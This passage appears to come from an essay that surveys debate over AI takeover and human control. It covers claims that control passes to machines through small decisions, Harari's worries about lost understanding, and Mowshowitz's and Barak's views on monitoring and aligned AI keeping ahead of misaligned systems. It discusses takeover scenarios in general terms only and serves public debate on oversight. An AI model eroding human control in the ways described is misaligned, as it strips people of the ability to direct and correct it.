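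Amodei accused unnamed rivals of using phrases such as "human control and agency" without substantially changing what they build. In *Human control over AI is more than an engineering problem*, O’Shei (2026) makes a related complaint about Altman. He argues that developers who refuse to use AI tools already lose promotions and jobs to colleagues who do, so software is helping to set the terms of human work before anyone has built superintelligence. He exaggerates when he says the situation Altman warns against has already arrived, since people can still change the rules under which firms compete. But he is right that control can pass to machines through many small decisions, none of which looks like a handover. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro also quotes, fears that within twenty years people will no longer understand finance, politics or science well enough to know what is happening.

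Mowshowitz thinks that most AI companies know handover is unwanted but have nothing better to offer. The only alternative he considers no worse than handover is not building superintelligent AI. Boaz Barak argued in 2022 that AI would not take over the world. According to Mowshowitz, Barak still wants people to keep control, with monitoring and with aligned AI systems that stay ahead of misaligned ones, but now expects this to fail on the present path. Mowshowitz also reports that Barak does not know a good way to set or enforce the limit on the pace of progress that keeping control would require.
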